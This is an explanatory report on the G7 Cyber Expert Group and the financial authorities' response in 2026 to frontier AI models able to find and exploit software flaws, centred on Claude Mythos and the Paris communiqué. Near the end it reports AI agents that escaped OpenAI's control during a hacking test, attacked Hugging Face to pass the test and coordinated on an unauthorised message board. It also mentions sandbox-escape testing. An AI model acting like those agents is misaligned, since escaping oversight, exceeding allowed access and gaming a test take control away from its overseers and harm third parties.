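# The G7 Cyber Expert Group's work on cyber threats from frontier AI after the May 2026 Paris communiqué

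## What the G7 finance ministers' Cyber Expert Group is

The G7 Cyber Expert Group is a committee of officials from the finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors of the G7 countries and the European Union. It advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors on how banks, payment systems and markets can prevent cyberattacks and recover from them. In May 2026 the ministers and governors met in Paris and issued a communiqué, an agreed public statement that is not legally binding. It recorded new work by the group on frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had alarmed financial authorities a month earlier with its skill at finding flaws in software. The group was to map the cyber risks and opportunities of frontier models, improve information sharing and identify best practices.

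### The finance track of the G7

The G7 is an informal grouping of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. One of the seven countries holds the presidency each calendar year. That country hosts the meetings, chooses the priorities and provides the resources for the work, according to the French Treasury's press kit for the Paris meeting, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026). France took over on 1 January 2026, and the United States is next. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) was looking forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the Cyber Expert Group.

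The G7 works in tracks, each with its own ministers, including finance, trade, foreign affairs and development. Finance is the oldest, since the G7 began in the 1970s as a response to the oil crisis and monetary instability. This track brings together the finance ministers and central bank governors of the seven countries, their European counterparts, including the president of the European Central Bank, and the heads of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Andrew Bailey appears twice on the French list of participants for Paris, as governor of the Bank of England and as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created to monitor risks to the global financial system.

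The ministers and governors meet only a few times a year. The French calendar for 2026 scheduled meetings in Washington in April, in Paris on 18 and 19 May, in the United States around the end of August, and in Bangkok in October. Between meetings, their deputies, who are senior officials from the same ministries and central banks, prepare the discussions and negotiate the texts, while working groups handle technical subjects. The results feed into the annual G7 leaders' summit, which France held in Evian from 15 to 17 June.

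Cybersecurity is one of many topics on the G7 finance ministers' agenda. France's three headline priorities for the finance track were global trade and payments imbalances, supplies of critical minerals, and partnerships with developing countries. Cyber crisis management and the risks from frontier AI came under a separate heading, financial stability. The programme for the first afternoon in Paris had a single ninety-minute slot for financial stability, new technologies and extreme weather.

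### Origin and membership

The G7 Cyber Expert Group dates from 2015, when Germany held the G7 presidency, according to *G7 Cyber Expert Group*, a page by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The group's first mandate was to survey how member countries approached cybersecurity in finance and to make recommendations to the finance ministers and central bank governors. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve described this mandate in a 2016 release, which appears in full in Finextra's *US Treasury and Fed welcome G-7 agreement on cybersecurity fundamentals*.

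Officials said they were working together because attackers operate across borders. "Sovereign borders do not contain these threats," said Sarah Bloom Raskin, then deputy secretary of the U.S. Treasury and co-chair of the group, in October 2016. In February of that year, hackers had stolen $81 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. VOA reported it as one of a series of thefts involving SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

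A second problem was the growing number of national rules. Lyndon Nelson (2018) told an IMF workshop, in a speech titled *Stock-take of global cyber security regulatory initiatives*, that 72% of jurisdictions in a Financial Stability Board survey had reported plans for new regulations, guidance or supervisory practices on cybersecurity in finance. Nelson was then the group's other co-chair and a senior bank supervisor at the Bank of England. He accepted that countries would differ, but warned that a bank working in many of them could spend on compliance what it might have spent on security. Shared principles were meant to make the national approaches more consistent.

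Each country sends several authorities. Germany's members are the finance ministry, the Bundesbank and the financial supervisor, BaFin. HM Treasury's *Chancellor chairs G7 Finance Track meeting on cyber security* (2021) gives the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises conduct in British financial markets, as an example of the other authorities alongside ministries and central banks. Nelson expected 23 authorities to join an exercise the group was preparing for 2019.

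The US Treasury and the Bank of England have jointly chaired the group and run its secretariat since its foundation, even though the chair of the finance track changes every January. At the end of 2025 the co-chairs were Cory Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the Treasury, and Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's executive director for supervisory risk, according to the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*.

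The group's mandate still needed renewing in November 2021, when Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, endorsed the renewal at a meeting with other G7 ministers and governors, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2021). The Bundesbank now describes the mandate as permanent and says the group meets about five times a year.

Financial industry representatives also attend these meetings. According to Nelson, each G7 country picks them from its national industry forums on cybersecurity, usually choosing the chairs, and they do not speak for individual banks. Some of these chairs had never met until the group brought them together.

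The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group is outside the finance track, and its work is separate from that of the Cyber Expert Group. It consists of national cybersecurity agencies, which deal with the security of government and the whole economy. ANSSI's *G7* (2026), a notice from the French agency, reports that the working group held its plenary in Paris on 27 May 2026, eight days after the finance ministers finished meeting there. AI was also on the working group's agenda.

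### What the group can and cannot do

The group reports to the ministers and governors, who give it tasks and endorse or publish what it writes. At their May 2016 meeting in Sendai, Japan, the ministers and governors welcomed the group's work, according to the Japanese G7 Presidency's *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors' Meeting* (2016). The group's first publication was a three-page document setting out eight basic elements of cybersecurity for financial firms and authorities. The ministers and governors endorsed it on 7 October 2016, alongside the IMF's annual meeting in Washington, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 countries endorse fundamental elements of cybersecurity*. It was published four days later.

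At their meeting in Bari, Italy, in May 2017, ministers told the group to speed up and deliver recommendations by October, The Wire reported. A second document, on how to assess a firm's cybersecurity, appeared on 13 October. In the accompanying press release, the G7 (2017) ministers and governors listed the group's next tasks, including work on risks from outside suppliers and proposals for cross-border crisis simulations.

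None of this output has legal force. The Ministry of Finance of Japan and Bank of Japan's *G7 Chair's Press Release* (2016) calls the 2016 elements "non-binding", and the ministers and governors called the 2017 document guidance but "legally non-binding". The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) claimed even less authority for its statement on AI, writing that it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

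The group cannot inspect or fine a bank, or order an AI company to hand over a model or delay its release. Such powers, where they exist, belong to the member authorities, each under its own law. A bank supervisor can examine the banks it supervises and require them to fix the problems it finds, but it has less power over their suppliers, and AI developers are not banks. This seriously limits the group's work on frontier AI, because the developers decide who may use a new model and when.

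The group's texts matter when a body with its own powers uses them. Nelson gave the example of the international association of insurance supervisors, which used the G7 elements as the basis for a draft paper on insurers' cybersecurity. He also expected the group's principles for penetration testing to help countries recognise one another's tests. In these tests, hired experts attack a firm's live defences to find gaps. A bank active in several countries might then avoid repeating much the same test for each supervisor.

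Besides writing, the group runs exercises in which authorities practise their joint response to a large attack. Ministers sometimes take part, as Yellen and her counterparts did in November 2021. Members also use the group to share information and coordinate during a real incident.

Nelson devoted some of his speech to why information sharing is hard. People use the phrase without settling what they will share, with whom, by what means and for what purpose. Authorities prefer to confide in those they already know, and political tension between countries makes that group smaller. In the first hours of an incident, the victim may not understand it well enough to tell others anything useful. A central database of the financial system's weaknesses would also be among the most valuable things an attacker could steal, so Nelson thought that industry might be better placed than a regulator to lead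 the gathering of such intelligence. Any attempt to pool what AI models find faces the same difficulty.

### How a cyberattack becomes a financial stability problem

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Ideally, the software's maker learns of a vulnerability before attackers do and issues a patch, and every organisation that runs the software installs it. Until an organisation installs the patch, an attacker with a working exploit can still get in, and attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw. Much of security is therefore upkeep, and Nelson attributed over 80% of successful attacks on firms to poor basic practice, such as badly managed vulnerabilities, faulty configuration and weak passwords.

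Financial institutions rely on third-party providers, outside companies that supply cloud computing, software or data processing. A bank cannot patch its provider's systems, and often has no alternative provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together held just over 60% of the world cloud market in early 2018, according to the figures Nelson used. Large providers can afford better defences than most of their customers, so moving to the cloud may well make a single bank safer, but it means that one successful attack can reach many banks at once. Attackers can also tamper with a supplier's legitimate software and let customers install it.

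An attack on one financial firm may affect others because they share software and providers, and because they depend on each other's payments. For its 2019 exercise, the group chose a scenario in which one of the world's largest banks is "financially viable, but operationally disabled" for several days. Such a bank has the money it owes but cannot send it. Those waiting to be paid must find cash elsewhere or delay their own payments, and the shortage spreads to firms that were not attacked. A central bank can lend to those who run short, but lending does not restore the disabled bank's systems. The bank's payments also cannot easily move to another channel, since payment and settlement systems have few substitutes.

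Cyber incidents can also damage confidence. Nelson argued that a severe outage at one or two retail banks could make customers of other banks doubt whether they could get to their own deposits. Corrupted data may be worse than an outage, because the damage can go unnoticed for a long time, and once it is discovered nobody is sure which records are correct. Unlike an accident such as a data centre fire, an attack can be planned to cause these effects, by hitting several systems at once or on the worst possible day.

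How likely this is depends a good deal on who is attacking. Nelson pointed out that ordinary criminals need a working financial system to profit from what they steal, so they have little reason to wreck it. States may have other aims. The case for involving public authorities is that a bank pays the full cost of its security but bears only part of the harm when an attack spreads, so it may spend too little or keep quiet about an incident that others need to hear about.

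By 2026 officials were describing the danger in much the same terms, but with more urgency. In its press kit, the French Treasury called cyber risk the "number one operational risk" for the financial sector, citing the sector's dependence on outside providers and the sophistication of the threats. The French wrote in May that the newest models pointed to a possible "huge leap" in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities. In a letter to G20 ministers and governors at the end of August, Bailey asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

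## Claude Mythos and the cyber threat to banks

In April 2026, finance officials began to treat frontier AI as an urgent risk to banks. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other companies built similar models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners named in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

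### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic's own researchers reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

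Mythos improved most over earlier models in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When the researchers asked Opus to write exploits for those flaws in the old version of Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

This test was easier than attacking a real browser. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a document on its abilities and risks, each of the 250 trials started from crashes that Opus had already found. The model faced only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos gained full control in only 4.4% of trials,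 according to chart figures in *Firefox 147*, on hugobowne's personal site. Opus gained full control in almost none.

Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

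Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of its reports on some of them so that it could later prove what it had found. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for security work. Carlini and colleagues attributed its security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so holding back one model could only delay the threat.

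### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

In April, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, published independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, and no model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

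Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. It estimates a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment.

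The simulated networks had no staff defending them and little of the security software that companies normally run. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Large banks monitor their networks around the clock, so for them this was the main gap in the testing. Anthropic's outside testers also tested whether Mythos could escape from an isolated computer. In their hardest test, the computer was up to date and properly configured, and the model found no new way out.

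These results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, matching Mythos's score from April. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these figures and also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend. The institute cautioned that only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its upper limit.

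### Why patching speed decides who gains

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws, and both benefit from a working exploit, which proves to a defender that a reported flaw is real and worth fixing. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), maintainers of open-source software mostly knew AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop" until early 2026, because the reports took almost no effort to produce but a lot of time to check. With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

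An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it as soon as it is found. A defender has to confirm the flaw, report it to whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update.

A published patch also gives attackers a starting point. Carlini and colleagues wrote that turning a known flaw into an exploit had taken a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that Mythos did it without help, much faster and at lower cost. A bank that spends several weeks testing an update before installing it can no longer count on few attackers being ready in that time. Installing updates without testing them is a poor solution, because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can.

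By late May there was evidence that patching lagged behind discovery. The *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. In its own scan of open-source projects, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day periods were still running and that it might have missed some unannounced fixes. But it also described maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

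Companies repairing their own code moved faster, mainly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. Customers of a separate Anthropic security product had used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A bank can also patch software it wrote itself quickly, but it has to wait for others to fix open-source components and suppliers' systems.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end. They compare Mythos to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but are now a standard tool for making software safer. The researchers accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

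### How Mythos reached the finance ministers

On the day of the announcement, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) said the two wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* adds that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He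 made it sound more routine, since the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings.

News of the meeting helped put officials and bankers abroad on alert, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*. Many of them met the following week in Washington, at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings. Concern about Mythos dominated the discussions there, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), but according to Bloomberg the war in the Middle East did. Andrew Bailey called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said it "could be really bad" in the wrong hands. But Bailey and other officials did not yet know enough to judge how large an advance Mythos was, and it was unclear how much Anthropic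 would share with authorities and banks outside the United States.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, made the same point in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He compared Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war had all but closed. Ministers knew the strait's location and size, but "the issue that we're facing with Anthropic is that it's an unknown, unknown," he said. He did not predict any particular attack.

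The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met the same week, on Wednesday 15 April (AFP, *France finance minister says Hormuz must open 'but not at any price'*, 2026). The French finance ministry's press release (2026), dated the next day, covers the economic effects of the war, critical minerals and support for Ukraine. It does not mention AI, cyber risk or Mythos.

The ministers had discussed Mythos in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that participants had raised the need for an international framework to govern AI, because no country could deal with the risks from Mythos on its own. One of them said that there was support for exploring the idea, but no clear way forward. According to Bloomberg, the Financial Stability Board would normally coordinate work on such a threat, but the subject fell to the G7 because some of the board's members do not want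 to be open about cyber weaknesses in a group that includes China. The G7's communiqué in May was the first public record of the ministers' concern.

### Katayama's figure of 70 percent

Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told reporters on 18 May that American companies had identified an ability "to detect vulnerabilities with a probability exceeding 70 percent" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). She gave no source and did not name the model, so this statistic from the Paris meeting needs checking.

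No published result for Mythos matches that description. The closest is the AI Security Institute's 73%, which is the success rate on expert-level challenges in systems that the testers had built to be broken into. The 181 Firefox exploits would be a 72% success rate if they came from the 250 trials in the system card, as the totals suggest, but in that test the model started with flaws that Opus had already found. Mythos also scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a description of each.

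A true detection rate would be the share of a program's flaws that a model finds. Nobody can calculate this for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Katayama's figure is best read as a loose version of one of these test scores. It does not mean that Mythos would find 70% of the vulnerabilities in a bank's systems.

### The sceptics' case

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found something "fishy" in the small number of patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports similar doubts about Mozilla's count of 271 vulnerabilities,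 because Mozilla's security advisory credited Claude with only three entries. One entry can cover many bugs, so the two numbers are compatible, but readers cannot derive the 271 from the advisory.

The best independent evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most carefully checked. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on the code. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE also reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Recognising a flaw is easier if the tester has already picked out the relevant code, but the result suggests part of the skill was already widespread.

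Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs both cases along with the other public evidence. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

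Epoch was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch thought Mythos's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save human time.

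The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about discovery than about exploits, and exploits were the main reason for Anthropic's caution. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a supervisor trying to judge the danger to banks can learn little from a count of ten thousand vulnerabilities without knowing which software they are in.

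### Attacks since May 2026

Models at least as capable as Mythos Preview soon followed. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June it released such a model, Fable 5, to the public, but passed users' cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. It gave a restricted group Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards. Epoch judged Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Anthropic later reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's own tests.

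The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katayama worried that three days of availability might already have raised the risk. At a press conference on 16 June, Katayama said that Japan had no definite assessment from Washington and had to allow for the worst case, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript.

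In July, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human attacker directing them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). The agents were trying to find out how to pass the test, not to make money or cause disruption. The incident showed that models could attack live systems outside a laboratory, which the April tests had left open. It is still unknown how they would do against a large bank's defences. The reports on the attack came out on 26 August, five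 days before the FSB (2026) published Bailey's warning to the G20 about frontier models.

Human attackers may get comparable tools before long. In its May update, Anthropic expected many AI companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. It warned that if one of them released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. The AI Security Institute also thought that access to the skills developers now restrict might spread over time.

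The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both gave organisations conventional advice. In April the institute recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. Anthropic recommended similar measures in May, including multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity. Such measures give some protection even when a patch comes late.

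There is little public evidence about banks in particular. Hugging Face is a technology company, and the AI Security Institute ran its attack tests on simulated networks. This evidence does not establish that anyone has used a frontier model to break into a bank, although banks have reasons to keep such incidents quiet. Anthropic's May update includes only one bank case, in which Mythos helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain the money. Patching the bank's own software would not have protected the customer's email account.

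## What the Paris communiqué and the Evian summit asked of the group

The ministers and governors issued two communiqués in Paris, both with the same title and dated 19 May 2026. Only the longer one (G7, 2026), which covers their meeting of 18 May, mentions the Cyber Expert Group. It has about thirty numbered paragraphs, and paragraph 21 is about cybersecurity.

The shorter communiqué has nine paragraphs and covers the meeting of 19 May, when the G7 ministers and governors also consulted their counterparts from Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. It deals with the global economy and with trade and payments imbalances, and does not mention AI or cyber risk. The four partner countries "welcomed the discussion", but the text is the G7's own.

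The ministers did not explain why they divided the material this way. The split probably follows the agendas of the two days, since the longer communiqué also contains the passages on tax, export credits and extreme weather. Another possible reason is that officials are reluctant to discuss cyber weaknesses in large groups.

News reports tended to treat the two texts as one. For example, Jiji Press's *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) quotes a sentence on the Middle East from the shorter communiqué and a phrase on the expert group from the longer one. It attributes both to a single "joint statement".

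### The wording of paragraph 21

Paragraph 21 mentions AI only in the last of its five sentences. In the first four, the ministers commit "to take actions" to strengthen their shared response capabilities and the financial sector's preparedness. They also note that a cross-border exercise is complete, mention work on quantum technologies, and announce that the Cyber Expert Group will address cyber incident management and undertake "broader threat assessments".

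The fifth sentence begins "Leveraging past work", but the ministers do not name this work. The most likely candidate is the G7 Cyber Expert Group's statement of September 2025, which encouraged governments to monitor AI and address the cyber risks it might bring. The phrase presents the work on frontier models as a continuation of the group's existing work and does not suggest an emergency.

Next, the ministers write that the group "is undertaking additional efforts", which describes work already in progress. They set the group an October deadline in 2017, but this paragraph contains no instructions. Strictly speaking, then, the ministers asked nothing of the group in the Paris communiqué, though they publicly backed its work.

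The first of these efforts is "to map cybersecurity risks and opportunities related to artificial intelligence". This is broader than the alarm over Mythos, since it covers every kind of AI and includes benefits as well as risks. The opportunities would presumably include banks using AI to find flaws in their own software. The task is also modest, since a map might list ways AI could help an attacker without estimating how likely or damaging each one is. The ministers did not specify who would receive the map.

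The words "where appropriate" come after the mapping task and before the other two, so they qualify only information sharing and best practices. They let the group decide when to share, so nobody could later accuse it of breaking a promise to share something. The phrase is routine in such texts, which makes it weak evidence of reluctance. The ministers also used it elsewhere in the communiqué, when discussing outside experts on critical minerals and data on non-bank lenders.

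The ministers did not say whether "enhance information sharing" meant that the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors in the group should tell each other more, tell banks more, or try to get more information from AI companies. This left open the questions about who shares what with whom that the group's former co-chair had raised in 2018. The answers affect how quickly and how secretly the group has to work. A warning about an unpatched flaw is useful to a bank for only a matter of days and is dangerous if it leaks, while a comparison of how supervisors question banks about AI can take months and do no harm if it becomes public.

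To "identify" best practices is to select methods that already work well at banks and authorities and that others can copy, which is a smaller task than devising a joint defence. The group has used the term for its written guidance, including a technical annex on best practices for reconnection, or restoring links to a firm after a cyberattack. The Bank of Japan announced the annex's publication in August 2026. If the AI work follows that model, it will produce voluntary advice.

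The communiqué cites "the recent developments regarding frontier AI models" as the reason for the extra work. It does not name Mythos, which Anthropic had announced six weeks earlier, and this phrase is its closest reference to it.

### What the ministers left out

Paragraph 21 names no model or company. This is the least surprising of the omissions, because other developers were already catching up with Anthropic and a text about Mythos alone would soon have been out of date.

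The ministers also set no deadline, provided no budget and did not require the group to publish anything or report back. The communiqué gives no date or figure on the cyber risks of AI, though it does on other subjects. The ministers expect an OECD report on taxing the digital economy by the end of 2026. They promise a workshop on private credit, meaning loans from lenders other than banks, in the second half of the year, and announce an event on critical minerals for 10 June. They also estimate that urgent repairs at the Chornobyl nuclear site will cost at least €500 million.

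The paragraph also gives AI developers no role. This may be the most important gap, because developers know the most about what their models can do. A group of financial authorities can map the risk without them, but would have to rely on published test results and whatever individual governments had learned in private.

Paragraph 24 of the communiqué, on AI in finance, addresses a different problem. The ministers welcome discussions between financial authorities and representatives of global financial institutions on the opportunities and risks of AI. They also want to know how quickly businesses are adopting AI and how those businesses expect it to affect productivity and jobs. A working group of G7 central banks is surveying businesses on this, and the results may go into an "AI dashboard" that the G7 planned to update and publish in November.

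Paragraph 24 covers firms' ordinary use of AI, and paragraph 21 covers the use of AI against them. Only paragraph 24 includes a date and a publication. It also includes a role for the private sector, but only for financial institutions, not technology companies.

### How "best practices" became "countermeasures"

Katayama, the Japanese finance minister, gave a much more definite account when she spoke to reporters in Paris on the evening of 18 May, before the communiqué came out. According to the Financial Services Agency's translation, she said the G7 had agreed to monitor cyber risks closely at the expert level and to "promptly share measures to address such risks among member countries". It would also develop "further concrete measures" in time for the leaders' summit at Evian in June. She named Mythos and upcoming models from OpenAI and Google.

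Katayama also said she had argued in the meeting for financial institutions to install patches promptly, for like-minded countries to have access to the models, and for the G7 to respond to any attack in a united way. She thought that "such matters should be decided" by the Evian summit. The agreement she reported was weaker than this Japanese position, since it was only to develop measures in the run-up to the summit.

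A reporter then asked what the G7 could do, and Katayama gave no example. The ministers had discussed the subject over a closed lunch under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. But she said that cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would "work intensively" over the next month. She thought it would be interesting to see how much of this could go into the leaders' declaration, which suggests that she was not sure.

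The word "countermeasures" first appears in the English record in that reporter's question. The reporter referred to an agreement to "promptly share countermeasures", whereas Katayama had spoken of "measures". The difference may just be a translator's choice, because *taisaku*, a common Japanese word for such steps, can be translated either way.

The next day Katayama held a second press conference, with the governor of the Bank of Japan, and kept closer to the published text. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), she reported an agreement to strengthen information exchange among G7 experts and to advance work on best practices. She still gave Mythos as an example of the models concerned, but did not repeat her remarks about sharing measures promptly or preparing concrete ones for Evian.

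By then, news outlets had already published the stronger version. Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026), datelined 18 May, reported an agreement to share information and "draw up concrete measures" against AI cyberattacks. The Nation, a newspaper in Thailand, changed the wording to "concrete steps". On 19 May, Jiji Press' *G7 Worried over Middle East Crisis Impact on Growth, Inflation* (2026) reported that the officials had "agreed to compile countermeasures" before the summit.

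The Jiji report that merged the two communiqués quotes the phrase about information sharing and best practices correctly. Its next sentence states, without attribution, that the G7 "will come up with specific countermeasures" before the summit. A reader would naturally take this as an explanation of the quoted phrase, but it appears to come from Katayama's briefing the day before, and nothing in the communiqué supports it.

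The official Japanese translation did not cause the change. The Japanese finance ministry's provisional version of paragraph 21 kept both "best practices" and "where appropriate". The translation made the text slightly firmer in two other places. The ministers' commitment "to take actions" became one to take concrete actions, and survey results that "may" go into the AI dashboard became due to go into it.

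MLex's *G7 finance chiefs call for resilient supply chains, coordinated financial markets* (2026), a summary by a news service that covers regulation, understates the communiqué rather than exaggerating it. It mentions only a call for "continued monitoring" of cyber threats in financial services, whereas the ministers describe several pieces of active work in paragraph 21. Someone who relied on the press in May could have believed that the G7 was about to produce a joint defence plan, or that it had only agreed to keep monitoring the threats.

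Katayama's account may be accurate even though the communiqué is vaguer, since she was in the room and ministers often agree on more in private than they are willing to publish. However, hers is the only detailed account from a participant, and she was pressing for more action. It is good evidence of what Japan wanted and what she expected to happen next, but weaker evidence that all seven countries had committed to those steps.

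### The leaders' statement at Evian

President Macron told the closing press conference that the G7 leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements at Evian, according to a transcript by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Judging by the titles that Macron and Focus 2030's *G7 France 2026* list, none was devoted to frontier AI or cybersecurity. The closest was a call for a safer digital space for minors.

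The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains the request to the Cyber Expert Group. Most of the statement is about energy, trade and global imbalances, but one paragraph covers AI and quantum technologies. Its wording on AI is close to what the finance ministers wrote a month earlier.

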